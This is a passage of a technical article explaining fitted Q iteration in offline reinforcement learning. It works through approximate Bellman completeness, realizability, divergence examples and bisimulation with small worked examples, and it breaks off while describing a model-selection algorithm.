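# Approximate Bellman Completeness in Fitted Q Iteration, and Why It Becomes Demanding as Function Classes Grow

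## Offline data, the Bellman operator and fitted Q iteration

Fitted Q iteration (FQI) is an algorithm that learns how to make a sequence of decisions from a fixed set of past records. It is a method for offline (or batch) reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with actions whose effects unfold over time, and in the offline setting the learner cannot try out actions of its own. FQI solves a series of ordinary regressions, one per decision, working from the last decision back to the first. Its standard guarantees depend on approximate Bellman completeness, which requires the set of candidate functions at each step to contain a close approximation to every regression target that the next step's set can produce.

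The offline setting matters most where experiments are costly or harmful. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. The environment in these cases includes patients, users or students, who are hard to simulate accurately. An offline learner can use logs of normal operation, which avoids the early mistakes that a learner experimenting freely would make on real people.

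### The decision process and the Bellman operator

In *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Jin and Li (2021) model the problem as an episodic Markov decision process. Each episode has H steps. At step h, the learner sees a state s, picks an action a from a finite set and receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1. The process then moves to the next state s′, whose distribution P_h(· | s, a) depends only on the current state, action and step. A policy picks an action for each state and step, and its value is its average total reward per episode.

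In a simple example, a clinic sees each patient twice, so H = 2. Every patient is ill at the first visit, and the doctor either treats or waits. The patient improves with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.4 if the doctor waits. The first visit carries no reward. At the second visit the doctor chooses again, and the reward is the patient's final health. With the best choice at that visit, the reward averages 0.9 for patients who had improved and 0.4 for those who had not.

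The optimal value function Q*_h(s, a) is the expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Knowing Q* solves the problem, because the best action in a state is the one with the highest Q* value. In the clinic, treating at the first visit has value 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and waiting has value 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

That calculation took the values at the second visit and carried them back one step. The Bellman operator T_h does the same for an arbitrary function f of states and actions:

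(T_h f)(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ max_a′ f(s′, a′) | s, a ]

The Bellman backup of f, written T_h f, is the expected reward at step h plus the expected best value of f at the next state. The optimal value functions satisfy Q*_h = T_h Q*_{h+1}, with Q*_{H+1} = 0 because there is no reward after the last step. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could start from zero, apply the operators from T_H back to T_1, and compute Q* exactly. An offline learner does not know these probabilities and has only a dataset. In a large state space, it also cannot store a separate value for every state, so it chooses its estimate for each step h from a function class F_h, which is a set of candidate value functions.

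### The algorithm

For each step h, the learner has n records (s, a, r, s′). The state-action pairs are drawn independently from a data distribution μ_h, which reflects the behavior of whoever collected the data, and each record contains a single next state. The records need not form complete episodes. Separate transitions at each step suffice for the analysis of FQI in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) once completeness holds.

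Backward FQI then runs as follows.

1. Set f_{H+1} = 0.
2. Start at h = H. For each record i at step h, compute the label y_i = r_i + max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′_i, a′).
3. Let f_h be the function f in F_h that minimizes the average of (f(s_i, a_i) − y_i)² over the n records.
4. Move to step h − 1 and repeat lines 2 and 3 until h = 1 is done.
5. Return the greedy policy, which at step h and state s takes the action with the highest f_h(s, a).

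At h = H the labels are simply the observed rewards. At every earlier step they contain a prediction, and the justification for regressing on them is a one-line identity. Hold f_{h+1} fixed and average the label over the possible next states:

E[ y | s, a ] = r_h(s, a) + E[ max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′, a′) | s, a ] = (T_h f_{h+1})(s, a)

The conditional mean of the label is exactly the Bellman backup of the function from the step after. Suppose the clinic's learner has fitted the second visit correctly. Among treated patients, about 70 per cent then carry the label 0.9 and about 30 per cent the label 0.4. No single label equals 0.75, but their mean does, and least squares estimates means. In symbols, the expected squared loss of a candidate f splits into two parts:

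E[ (f(s, a) − y)² ] = E[ (f(s, a) − (T_h f_{h+1})(s, a))² ] + E[ Var(y | s, a) ]

Only the first part depends on f, so the second, which is noise from the random transitions, does not affect which candidate f is chosen.

Fitting all the steps at once would lose this property. Duan and colleagues show that if f_{h+1} is chosen together with f_h, the variance term changes with the candidate and biases the result. In the clinic example, the correct second-visit function would incur a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.0525 on treated patients, while a false one that gave improved and unimproved patients the same value would incur none. Correcting the bias directly requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which logged data rarely contain. FQI avoids the bias by fixing f_{h+1} before it fits f_h.

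The frozen target must not depend on the data used for the regression. *Fitted Q-Iteration*, a University of Washington lecture by Jamieson, uses fresh data at each step, so that f_{h+1} is independent of the records at step h. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) analyses data that the learner gathers as it goes, using a new batch in each round and conditioning on the history to keep the target fixed. The identity no longer holds if old experience is reused without restriction. One independent sample can still be reused in every round, but the proof must then cover all pairs of fitted function and target at once.

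Each step is therefore ordinary regression, except that the target depends on the learner's own earlier estimate. If its second-visit function wrongly gives unimproved patients 0.8 instead of 0.4, the target for treatment at the first visit becomes 0.87, and more data for the first-visit regression will not correct the error.

### Coverage, error and size

Realizability requires F_h to contain the optimal value function Q*_h at every step h. In the clinic example, it would fail if every function in F_1 gave treating and waiting the same value, because their true values are 0.75 and 0.60.

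The concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair to how often the data contain it. Suppose improved patients whose doctor waits make up 5 per cent of the second-visit records. A policy that treats first and then waits puts 70 per cent of patients in that group, so C is at least 14. The definition includes all policies because, as Jamieson points out, the proof needs the data to cover the paths of both the optimal policy and the learned one, and nobody knows the learned one in advance. The ratio works best with finitely many actions. Haußmann and colleagues show that it is infinite when actions are continuous, the data come from smooth random exploration and the policy picks one exact action in each state.

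The Bellman error measures how far a learned sequence f = (f_1, …, f_H) is from agreeing with its own backups:

E(f) = (1/H) Σ_h ‖ f_h − T_h f_{h+1} ‖²_{μ_h}

The double bars with the subscript denote the mean squared difference under the data distribution. If the clinic's f_2 is exact and f_1 differs from its backup by 0.2 on every logged pair, the Bellman error is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02. Q* has zero Bellman error.

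The excess risk of a learned function f̂ is its Bellman error minus the smallest Bellman error in the class, E(f̂) − min E(f). The minimum is subtracted because the class may contain no function with zero Bellman error, and the learner shouldn't be penalized for that. For example, if f̂ has Bellman error 0.02 and the best function in the class has 0.005, the excess risk is 0.015.

The user of a policy cares about policy loss, which is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the learned one. A clinic that always waits at the first visit and then acts optimally earns 0.60 when it could have earned 0.75, so its policy loss is 0.15. Policy loss is awkward to minimize directly because a tiny change in f can flip the greedy action and make the loss jump. Duan and colleagues compare it to the error rate in classification, which has the same problem, and use the Bellman error as a smoother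 substitute. When concentrability is finite, a small Bellman error guarantees a small policy loss.

The remaining quantity is the size of the class, since picking out a good member of a larger class takes more data. For a finite class, size is measured by the log-size, ln |F|. A class of a million functions has log-size 13.8, and squaring the number of functions only doubles that. For an infinite class, one substitute is the logarithm of a covering number, which is the smallest number of functions that come within a chosen distance of every member. For neural networks of fixed architecture with p weights and suitably bounded layers, Haußmann and colleagues put this logarithm at the order of p log n.

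Duan and colleagues use Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach an independent fair coin flip σ_i = ±1 to each of n data points x_i, and take

R_n(F) = E[ sup_f (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

where the supremum is over f in F. A rich class contains some function that lines up with almost any pattern of flips, so its complexity is high. For linear functions of d features, with features of length at most 1 and coefficients of length at most H, the complexity is at most H√(2d/n). Fifty features and 10,000 records give 0.1H. For a finite class the bound is 2H√(ln |F|/n) once n exceeds the log-size, so log-size and Rademacher complexity tell much the same story there.

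### The discounted version and the algorithm's history

Much of the literature treats a process with no last step, in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. The rewards and transitions are the same at every step, so one function class F and one operator T replace the H classes and H operators. The learner starts from any f_0 in F and repeats the regression K times, using the labels r + γ max_a′ f_{k−1}(s′, a′) in round k. Q* is the unique function that T leaves unchanged.

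Stopping after K rounds causes a loss that shrinks like γ^K. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on this loss for exact value iteration. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of size at most B, the bound is below 0.01B after 94 rounds. Fitted functions add their own errors. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that FQI may also oscillate without a fixed point, although finite-sample guarantees can still hold.

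Alternating a backup with a fitting step predates the name fitted Q iteration (FQI). Gordon's *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) proved that fitted value iteration converges for a class of approximators that includes k-nearest-neighbour averaging, and his *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (1995) added convergence results for two algorithms that approximate the Q function. Ormoneit and Sen recast the problem in 2002 as a sequence of kernel regressions. Ernst and colleagues first described FQI in *Iteratively Extending Time Horizon Reinforcement Learning* and named it in their 2005 paper, which used ensembles of decision trees for the regressions. Because nobody can predict the shapes of the functions in the sequence, they wanted a regression method flexible enough to model all of them, a requirement that bears directly on completeness.

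Riedmiller used neural networks for the regressions in the same year. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, descends from FQI and trains one network on labels from a second, the target network. Chen and Jiang regard DQN as a stochastic approximation of FQI when it runs on data from another policy and the target network changes slowly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) explicitly reduces DQN to FQI by replacing its memory of past transitions with independent samples and assuming large batches. FQI is still used and studied. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) extends its theory to decisions that are whole curves or surfaces, such as a robot's trajectory or the intensity map of a radiation beam.

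### Why a richer class is not always safer

In supervised learning the target is fixed, so adding functions to a class never makes its best approximation to the target worse. The larger class may need more data and may overfit.

FQI lacks this safeguard, because the class at step h + 1 determines which targets the class at step h may have to fit. Adding a function f to F_{h+1} adds a possible target, its backup T_h f, and F_h may have no member near it. Chen and Jiang note that adding functions never harms realizability but may break completeness. A richer class, the usual remedy for a poor fit, can therefore leave FQI with targets that it fits worse than before. Realizability alone does not keep the procedure stable either. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy on fitted Q evaluation, the variant of FQI that estimates the value of one given policy. It can diverge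 with infinite data and exact minimization, even when the class is a one-dimensional linear family that contains the true value function.

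## What completeness requires of the class at each step

Least squares can recover the conditional mean of its labels only if the function class contains that mean or a close approximation to it. Statisticians call such a regression well specified. In FQI, the conditional mean at step h is the backup T_h f_{h+1}, so F_h must contain that backup. Completeness imposes this requirement on every regression in the backward pass.

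### The backward pass, step by step

At h = H the learner starts from f_{H+1} = 0. The backup T_H 0 is the expected reward r_H, so this step is ordinary regression with a fixed target, and F_H has to contain that one function. In the clinic, r_H consists of four numbers, the average final health of improved and of unimproved patients under each of the doctor's two choices.

At h = H − 1 the target is T_{H−1} f_H, where f_H is the function the learner has just fitted. With a finite sample, f_H differs somewhat from r_H, and a different sample of patients would have given a different f_H and therefore a different target. Jiang and Xie remove this dependence on the sample by allowing the fitted function to be any member of F_H, so F_{H−1} must contain T_{H−1} f for every f in F_H.

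The same reasoning applies at h = H − 2. F_{H−1} contains the backups required at step H − 1, but usually many other functions too, because designers tend to pick a standard family such as linear functions or neural networks. F_{H−2} has to contain the backup of every function in F_{H−1}, and so on down to h = 1.

In the clinic example, every patient is ill at the first visit, so a function in F_1 is a pair of numbers, the value of treating and the value of waiting. Let u be the best value that f_2 gives an improved patient, and v the best value that it gives an unimproved one. The backup of f_2 is then the pair (0.7u + 0.3v, 0.4u + 0.6v). This is (0.75, 0.60) for the true values u = 0.9 and v = 0.4, and (0.71, 0.62) for a slightly wrong fit with u = 0.8 and v = 0.5. If F_2 allows u and v to take any values between 0 and 1, F_1 has to contain every pair that this formula can produce.

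That is more than a single run needs, since one run produces only H targets. With a large sample, f_H is probably close to r_H, and targets far from the truth rarely arise. With unlimited data on every state and action, realizability alone would be enough for the finite-horizon algorithm, because f_H would equal Q*_H, the next target would be Q*_{H−1}, which F_{H−1} contains, and so on back to the first step. Completeness matters because finite samples introduce errors, and it controls what happens to those errors afterward.

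### The exact and the approximate form

Exact completeness is the condition

T_h f ∈ F_h for every f in F_{h+1} and every h = 1, …, H, with F_{H+1} = {0}.

F_h may contain more than these backups, and it may be a different kind of family from F_{h+1}, because the condition only links each class to the one after it. Some papers, such as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use one class F for all steps. The condition then becomes T_h F ⊆ F for every h, so F has to be closed under every Bellman operator.

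Exact completeness is a lot to hope for, so Duan and colleagues allow some slack. They assume that for every step h

sup_{f_{h+1} ∈ F_{h+1}} inf_{f_h ∈ F_h} ‖ f_h − T_h f_{h+1} ‖²_{μ_h} ≤ ε.

The completeness error is the smallest ε that satisfies the condition. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, using a narrow class for the clinic's first visit as an example. Suppose the designer is convinced that treating is worth exactly 0.15 more than waiting, so F_1 contains only pairs of the form (x + 0.15, x). The true pair (0.75, 0.60) belongs to this class. Suppose also that F_2 contains the true second-visit values.

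The norm averages the gap between a candidate and the target over the data, so the completeness error reflects the fit only where there are data. Take a fitted f_2 with u = v = 0.6, whose backup is (0.6, 0.6). If half the records are of treated patients, the best candidate has x = 0.525 and misses by 0.075 for both actions, giving a mean squared distance of 0.0056. If 90 per cent of the patients received treatment, the best candidate is closer to the target for treatment, and the distance drops to 0.0020. If no doctor ever waited, the distance would be zero, even though the fitted function's value for waiting would be 0.45 and the backup's is 0.6.

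The infimum is the approximation error of the best candidate for a given target. Because it is inside the supremum, each target may have its own best candidate.

The supremum then takes the worst target that F_{h+1} can produce. In the clinic, the two numbers in a backup differ by 0.3(u − v). Suppose all values in F_2 lie between 0 and 1, and every function in it assigns improved patients a value at least as high as unimproved ones. The difference then ranges from 0 to 0.3, which is always within 0.15 of the difference built into F_1, and the completeness error with half the patients treated is 0.0056. If F_2 also allows the reverse ranking, the difference can be −0.3 and the completeness error rises to 0.0506. A reasonable sample would almost never produce a fit that values unimproved patients so far above improved ones, but the supremum still includes it.

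Finally, ε is in squared units of value because the distance is squared. An ε of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 on every record, or an error of 1 on one record in a hundred and none on the rest. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) instead defines the error with an unsquared norm, so an error of 0.1 there corresponds to ε = 0.01 if its norm is the data-weighted one used here.

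### The origin of the inherent Bellman error

The completeness error is often called the inherent Bellman error, a name that comes from *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008). Munos and Szepesvári studied a discounted Markov decision process with a simulator, and fitted functions of the state alone. They wanted bounds like those for regression, with separate terms for the error due to the limited function class and the error due to the finite sample.

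In regression theory, the analyst usually obtains the first term by choosing a reference class in advance and finding the function in it that F approximates worst. The error of F is the distance from that function to its best approximation in F. The reference class is typically a smoothness class, such as the functions whose slope stays below some limit. If the unknown target belongs to the reference class, F approximates it at least this well, so the analyst needs to know nothing else about it.

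Munos and Szepesvári rejected this measure because of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1996 divergence result and a similar 1995 counterexample by Baird. In both, the approximation error for the final target is zero, so it can't explain the failure. The algorithm regresses on backups of its own estimates, never directly on the final target, and a reference class chosen without regard to the process may be unrelated to those backups.

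Their solution was to replace the reference class by TF, the set of backups of functions in F. The inherent Bellman error is then

d(TF, F) = sup_{g ∈ F} inf_{f ∈ F} ‖ f − Tg ‖.

This definition takes both the candidates and the targets from F, with no outside class, and the process enters through T. Munos and Szepesvári describe the quantity as a measure of how well the class is aligned with the dynamics and rewards. A fixed smoothness class becomes useful again when the process is smooth, because it then contains all the backups of a bounded class.

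Munos and Szepesvári measure the miss with an unsquared, data-weighted p-norm, which for p = 2 corresponds to the square root of ε. Earlier analyses used the supremum norm, which is the largest miss at any state. Munos and Szepesvári expected the p-norm to give tighter bounds because the supremum norm is sensitive to outliers. If the miss is 1 on one record in a hundred and 0 on the rest, the supremum norm is 1 and the 2-norm is 0.1.

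FQI uses action values instead of state values, which changes the operator but not the idea. With state values, the maximum over actions is outside the expectation, so it is taken over noisy averages and is too high on average. Munos and Szepesvári had to simulate many next states for each action to keep this bias small. With action values, the maximum is inside the expectation, so one logged next state per record is enough.

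### Completeness compared with realizability

Realizability requires F_h to contain one particular function, the optimal Q*_h, while completeness requires it to contain the Bellman backup T_h f of every f in F_{h+1}. In the finite-horizon setting, completeness implies realizability by backward induction. F_{H+1} contains only the zero function, which is Q*_{H+1}. If F_{h+1} contains Q*_{h+1}, then by completeness F_h contains T_h Q*_{h+1}, which equals Q*_h.

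The approximate version works similarly. We choose f_H in F_H within squared distance ε of r_H, then f_{H−1} in F_{H−1} within ε of T_{H−1} f_H, and so on back to the first step. Every term of the Bellman error is then at most ε, and so is their average. Duan and colleagues use this to conclude that the smallest Bellman error in the class is at most ε. Each chosen function is within ε of the backup of the next one, but may be further than that from Q* because errors can accumulate over many steps.

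A discounted process has no last step from which to start the induction. Chen and Jiang use a different argument to show that a complete finite class must contain Q*. If f is in such a class F, then so are Tf, T²f, T³f and so on. The largest difference from Q* shrinks by at least the factor γ each time, so the sequence can't repeat itself before it reaches Q*. Since F is finite, the sequence must reach Q*. An infinite complete class need not contain Q*. Suppose there is a single state with zero reward and F is the set of all positive constants. A backup multiplies a constant by γ and leaves it positive, so F is complete. Q* is zero, so it is not in F, though members of F come arbitrarily close to it.

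Realizability does not imply completeness, and the narrow class for the clinic is a counterexample. F_1 contains the true pair (0.75, 0.60) and F_2 contains the true second-visit values, but the backup (0.6, 0.6) is not in F_1. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) stresses that realizability constrains the backup of only one function under T_h. All the other backups may be arbitrarily complicated.

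It is less obvious that this makes completeness harder to satisfy in practice, since neither condition is easy to check. To know whether F_1 contains the required pairs, the designer of the clinic's class would have to know the improvement probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, which the learner doesn't have. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes completeness as rarely verifiable in advance and recommends checking the residuals of the fit instead. The other condition is also hard to check, because Q* is unknown. Munos and Szepesvári therefore argue that having to approximate only one function may be a small advantage, since a designer who can't identify that function has to rely on general properties of the process, such as smoothness, in either case. They concede that the self-referential definition of the inherent Bellman error may make it harder to design a class. Their argument is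 persuasive for broad, generic classes but weaker when experts know roughly what Q* looks like, because that knowledge is of little help in predicting the backups of wrong functions.

### A class that contains the answer and still fails

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, give an example with two states and no choice of actions. From either state, the process moves to the second state. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The class consists of the functions with value θ in the first state and 2θ in the second, for any real number θ. It contains the true value function, at θ = 0.

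Suppose the current estimate is (θ, 2θ). Both states lead to the second one, whose estimated value is 2θ, so the target is 2γθ in both states. With equal weight on the two states, least squares chooses the new parameter θ′ to minimize

(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ′ = 6γθ, or θ′ = 1.2γθ. The estimate grows whenever γ is above 5/6 and θ is not zero. At γ = 0.9 it grows by 8 per cent a round and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 rounds. With γ = 1, as in the finite-horizon setting, it grows by 20 per cent a step and is about 38 times as large after 20 steps.

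Finite-horizon FQI begins with f_{H+1} = 0, and if θ is exactly zero it stays zero. If the recorded rewards fluctuate around zero, however, the regression at the last step returns a small non-zero θ, say 0.01, which grows to 0.38 by the time FQI has worked back 20 steps. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting this 38-fold growth takes about 1,470 times as many records. Another 20 steps would multiply that figure by 1,470 again.

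The values grow because of the fit, not the backup. With γ = 1, the backup turns (θ, 2θ) into (2θ, 2θ), which leaves the largest value unchanged. This target is the same in both states, and the only function in the class with that property is zero. The least-squares fit is (1.2θ, 2.4θ), which is too low in the first state and too high in the second. The next target depends only on the second state, so the algorithm carries the overestimate forward and never uses the underestimate.

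The completeness error reflects this. The best fit misses the target by 0.8γθ in the first state and 0.4γθ in the second, so the mean squared distance is (0.64 + 0.16)γ²θ²/2 = 0.4γ²θ². Since θ can be any real number, the supremum is infinite, even though the smallest Bellman error in the class is zero. Munos and Szepesvári take the infinite supremum as evidence that they had found the right measure, because a bound with an infinite term is consistent with divergence. If the values must lie between −H and H, as Duan and colleagues assume, the completeness error is finite and equals H²/8 for γ = 1, which is 50 for a horizon of 20. Every true value in this problem is zero, and the class containing only the zero function would have a completeness error of zero.

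Brantley and Kakade's *RL with Linear Features* describes the general pattern behind the example. The ideal fit at step h is the function that least squares would return from unlimited data, given the current estimate at step h + 1. The learner's error at step h is at most the distance from its fit to the ideal fit, which is sampling error, plus the distance from the ideal fit to Q*_h, which is error inherited from later steps. Under completeness, the ideal fit equals the backup of the estimate. Averaging over next states and taking the best action can't increase the largest difference between two functions, so the inherited error is no larger than the total error one step later. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the sampling errors, so a sampling error of 0.01 at each of 20 steps gives at most 0.2.

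Without completeness, the ideal fit is a projection of the backup onto the class, and a projection can increase the largest difference. For linear functions of d features, with data spread as favourably as possible over the features, Brantley and Kakade bound the increase by a factor of √d per step. With four features, the bound over 20 steps is a factor of about a million, though the increase in a particular problem may be far smaller.

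In the two-state example, the growth also depends on how the data are split between the states. If a share p of the records comes from the first state, the same calculation gives θ′ = γθ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p), and the mean squared distance from the target to the class is 4p(1 − p)γ²θ²/(4 − 3p). For γ = 1 and a current estimate of θ = 1, these formulas give the following values:

| Share of records from the first state | Growth per step | Mean squared distance to the target | Visits to the second state relative to the data |
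|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 99 per cent | 1.96 | 0.038 | 100 |
| 100 per cent | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is the concentrability ratio for the second state from the second step onwards, when the process is always in that state. As more of the records come from the first state, the estimate grows faster, yet its distance to the target falls. When all the records come from the first state, the fit is perfect on the data and the estimate doubles at every step. A small completeness error is therefore reassuring only if the concentrability coefficient is also small.

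If all the records come from the second state, where the process spends its time, the growth stops even though the class is no richer. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) explores this possibility by reweighting the regressions used to evaluate a fixed policy.

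## Why adding functions can break completeness

Write ε_h for the completeness error at step h alone:

ε_h = sup_{f ∈ F_{h+1}} inf_{g ∈ F_h} ‖ g − T_h f ‖²_{μ_h}

Adding a function to F_h may lower ε_h but can't raise it, because F_h appears in ε_h only under the infimum. For h > 1, F_h also supplies the targets at step h − 1. It appears in ε_{h−1} only under the supremum, so the same addition may raise that error but can't lower it. Only F_1 can grow without this risk, because no step comes before it.

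Suppose the clinic also records whether a patient's blood pressure is high or low. Blood pressure stays the same between visits and has no effect on health, and half the patients in each treatment group have high pressure. At first neither class uses it. F_1 contains every pair of values between 0 and 1, F_2 contains every function of health and treatment with values in that range, and the completeness error is zero. The designer then adds blood pressure as an input to the second-visit model, so F_2 now contains a function that equals 1 for patients with high pressure and 0 for the rest. Its backup at the first visit takes the same values, but no function in F_1 depends on blood pressure. The best fit is 0.5 for everyone, and ε_1 rises from 0 to 0.25. Adding blood pressure to F_1 as well returns ε_1 to 0. The classes contain Q* throughout, because Q* doesn't depend on blood pressure.

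The figure of 0.25 is again a worst case. If chance patterns in the sample made the fitted values for the two groups differ by 0.02, the first-visit regression would miss its target by only 0.01.

When a single class F is used for all steps, each added function can help fit existing targets but also creates a new target that F must fit. Whether adding it brings F closer to completeness depends on the decision process. In the discounted setting, the class containing only Q* is complete because TQ* = Q*. The class of all functions is also complete, but it is far too large to learn from. A designer who starts with the first class and keeps adding functions may pass through incomplete classes on the way to the second. Jiang and Xie call completeness a non-monotone assumption for this reason, and Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy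 Concentrability*, list non-monotonicity among the drawbacks of completeness relative to realizability.

### An example with three states

Consider a process with three states and no choice of actions. State s1 leads to itself, s2 leads to s1, and s3 leads to itself. All rewards are zero, there is no discounting, the records are spread evenly over the states, and values lie between 0 and 1. The backup of a function with values (f1, f2, f3) is then (f1, f1, f3).

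The designer divides the states into cells, and F contains every function that is constant on each cell. If all three states are in one cell, every function in F has the form (c, c, c) and equals its own Bellman backup, so the completeness error is 0.

If the class now separates s1 from the other two states, its functions have the form (a, b, b), and the backup of such a function is (a, a, b). The class has to give s2 and s3 the same value, so the best approximation uses the midpoint of a and b, which is off by half their difference at each of the two states. The mean squared distance is (a − b)²/6. It is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, so the completeness error is 1/6.

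With three cells, F contains every function and the error is 0 again. Each class contains the one before it, and all of them contain Q*, which is zero everywhere.

Letting the classes at steps h and h + 1 differ separates the two effects. The entries are the values of ε_h.

| Class at step h | One cell at step h + 1 | Two cells at step h + 1 | Three cells at step h + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
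| Two cells | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Three cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error never increases down a column, as the class used for fitting grows, and never decreases along a row, as the set of targets grows. When the same class is used for both, enlarging it moves along the diagonal, where the error goes from 0 to 1/6 and back to 0.

Completeness depends on which states share a cell, not just on the number of cells. If s1 and s2 share a cell and s3 has its own, every function in the class has the form (a, a, b) and is its own backup. If s1 and s3 share a cell and s2 has its own, the backup of (a, b, a) is (a, a, a), which is also in the class. Of the five ways to divide three states into cells, only the one that groups s2 with s3 and leaves s1 alone gives an incomplete class.

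Incompleteness does little harm in this process. FQI starts from zero and stays there unless noise in the recorded rewards pushes it away, and even then, averaging within cells never increases the largest difference between two functions. Incompleteness can do more harm in other processes. In *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that adding a single function can cause a constant gap in performance, and that more data does not offset this gap as it does the usual drawback of a rich class.

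Adding a single function can break completeness even in a problem with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9. The first action gives a reward of 0.1 and the second gives none, so their optimal values are 1 and 0.9. The class containing only Q* is complete. Now add a function f that assigns the actions values of 9 and 10, which puts them in the wrong order. The backup of f is (9.1, 9), which is outside the class and much closer to f than to Q*. If FQI starts at f, it therefore returns f in every round, however much data it has. The resulting policy never collects a reward, so its loss is 1.

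The failure depends on starting at f. Finite-horizon FQI starts from zero, and there an added function does its damage through sampling error.

### Completeness and bisimulation

For classes built from cells, Chen and Jiang give an exact test of completeness in terms of the process. A division of the states into cells is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same cell satisfy two conditions for every action a:

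- r(s, a) = r(t, a)
- for every cell x, the probability of moving into x is the same from (s, a) as from (t, a)

States in the same cell may lead to different individual states, as long as they have the same probability of reaching any given cell. Chen and Jiang prove that the class of functions constant on each cell is complete if and only if the division into cells is a bisimulation.

If the division is a bisimulation, the class is complete. When f is constant on each cell, its best value at the next state depends only on that state's cell. Two states in the same cell reach every cell with the same probabilities, so their expected next values are equal. Their rewards are also equal, so T f is constant on each cell and belongs to the class.

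For the other direction, suppose the division is not a bisimulation. Then some function in the class has a backup outside the class. If two states in one cell have different rewards for some action, the zero function is an example, because its backup is the reward function. If they differ in their transitions, call them s and t, where s has the higher reward if their rewards also differ. Let f equal the largest allowed value V on every cell that s reaches with higher probability than t does, and 0 on all other cells. The expected next value is then higher from s than from t. The reward at s is at least as high as at t, so it can't cancel this difference, and T f takes different values within one cell.

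In the three-state process, s2 always moves into the cell {s1}, while s3 always stays in {s2, s3}. The construction gives the function (1, 0, 0), the worst case found above.

Chen and Jiang also prove an approximate version. Let e_R be the largest reward gap between two states in one cell. Let e_P be the largest gap between their transitions, which is the sum over cells of the absolute differences in probability. For the worst function in the class, the largest miss of the best fit at any state lies between

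max( e_R/2, γ e_P V/4 ) and e_R/2 + γ e_P V/4.

The two-cell class has e_R = 0 and e_P = 2. With V = 1 and γ = 1, both limits equal 1/2, which is the approximation error at each of s2 and s3. The mean squared error over the three states is 1/6.

The equivalence explains why refining a division can break completeness. Splitting a cell adds functions that tell its parts apart. Completeness then requires any two states that still share a cell to reach each part with equal probability, which may force further splits at earlier steps. A coarse division avoids this by making few distinctions. Jiang and Xie point out that if all rewards are zero, putting every state in one cell is a bisimulation, however complicated the transitions are.

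It also shows what FQI does when the condition fails. Chen and Jiang prove that FQI with such a class gives the same results as value iteration in a model whose states are the cells and whose probabilities are estimated from the pooled records. In the two-cell model, the cell {s2, s3} leads to s1 half the time and back to itself half the time, although neither s2 nor s3 behaves that way.

### Choosing a class from data

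In supervised learning, a designer can fit several classes and keep the one with the lowest squared loss on held-out records, because all the classes predict the same labels. In FQI, each class generates its own labels, so the losses aren't directly comparable. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that comparing them favours classes whose predictions vary little, because of the same label variance that biases a joint fit of all the steps.

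The clinic example shows how badly selecting a class by held-out loss can go. Suppose there is no choice at the second visit, and an improved patient is worth 0.9 and an unimproved one 0.4. Half of the first-visit records are of treated patients, and 95 per cent of the second-visit records are of improved ones. A class that separates improved from unimproved patients has zero Bellman error, but its first-visit labels vary between 0.9 and 0.4, which leaves a loss of 0.056. A class that gives all second-visit patients the same value fits 0.875, with a loss of 0.012 at that visit. Its first-visit labels are then constant, so it has no loss there. Noise in the final health adds the same amount to both totals, so the second class has the lower held-out loss and is selected, even though it gives treating and waiting the same value.

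Another approach is to run FQI with every class and estimate the value of each resulting policy. This is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's value from data that a different policy generated. Importance sampling needs no function class because it reweights whole episodes, but its variance can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the doctors in the data choose between two actions at random, a weight can reach 4 in two visits and about a million in 20. Fitted Q evaluation avoids these weights but needs a function class of its own. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the evaluation methods used to tune the training algorithm need tuning themselves.

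Lee and colleagues' algorithm, ModBE, makes the losses comparable by fitting two classes to the same labels. It takes a nested sequence of classes F^(1) ⊆ F^(2) ⊆ … ⊆ F^(M), each used for all steps, and splits the records 80/20 into training and validation sets.

1. Run FQI on the training set with the current class F^(k), starting at k = 1. Call the result f_1, …, f_H.
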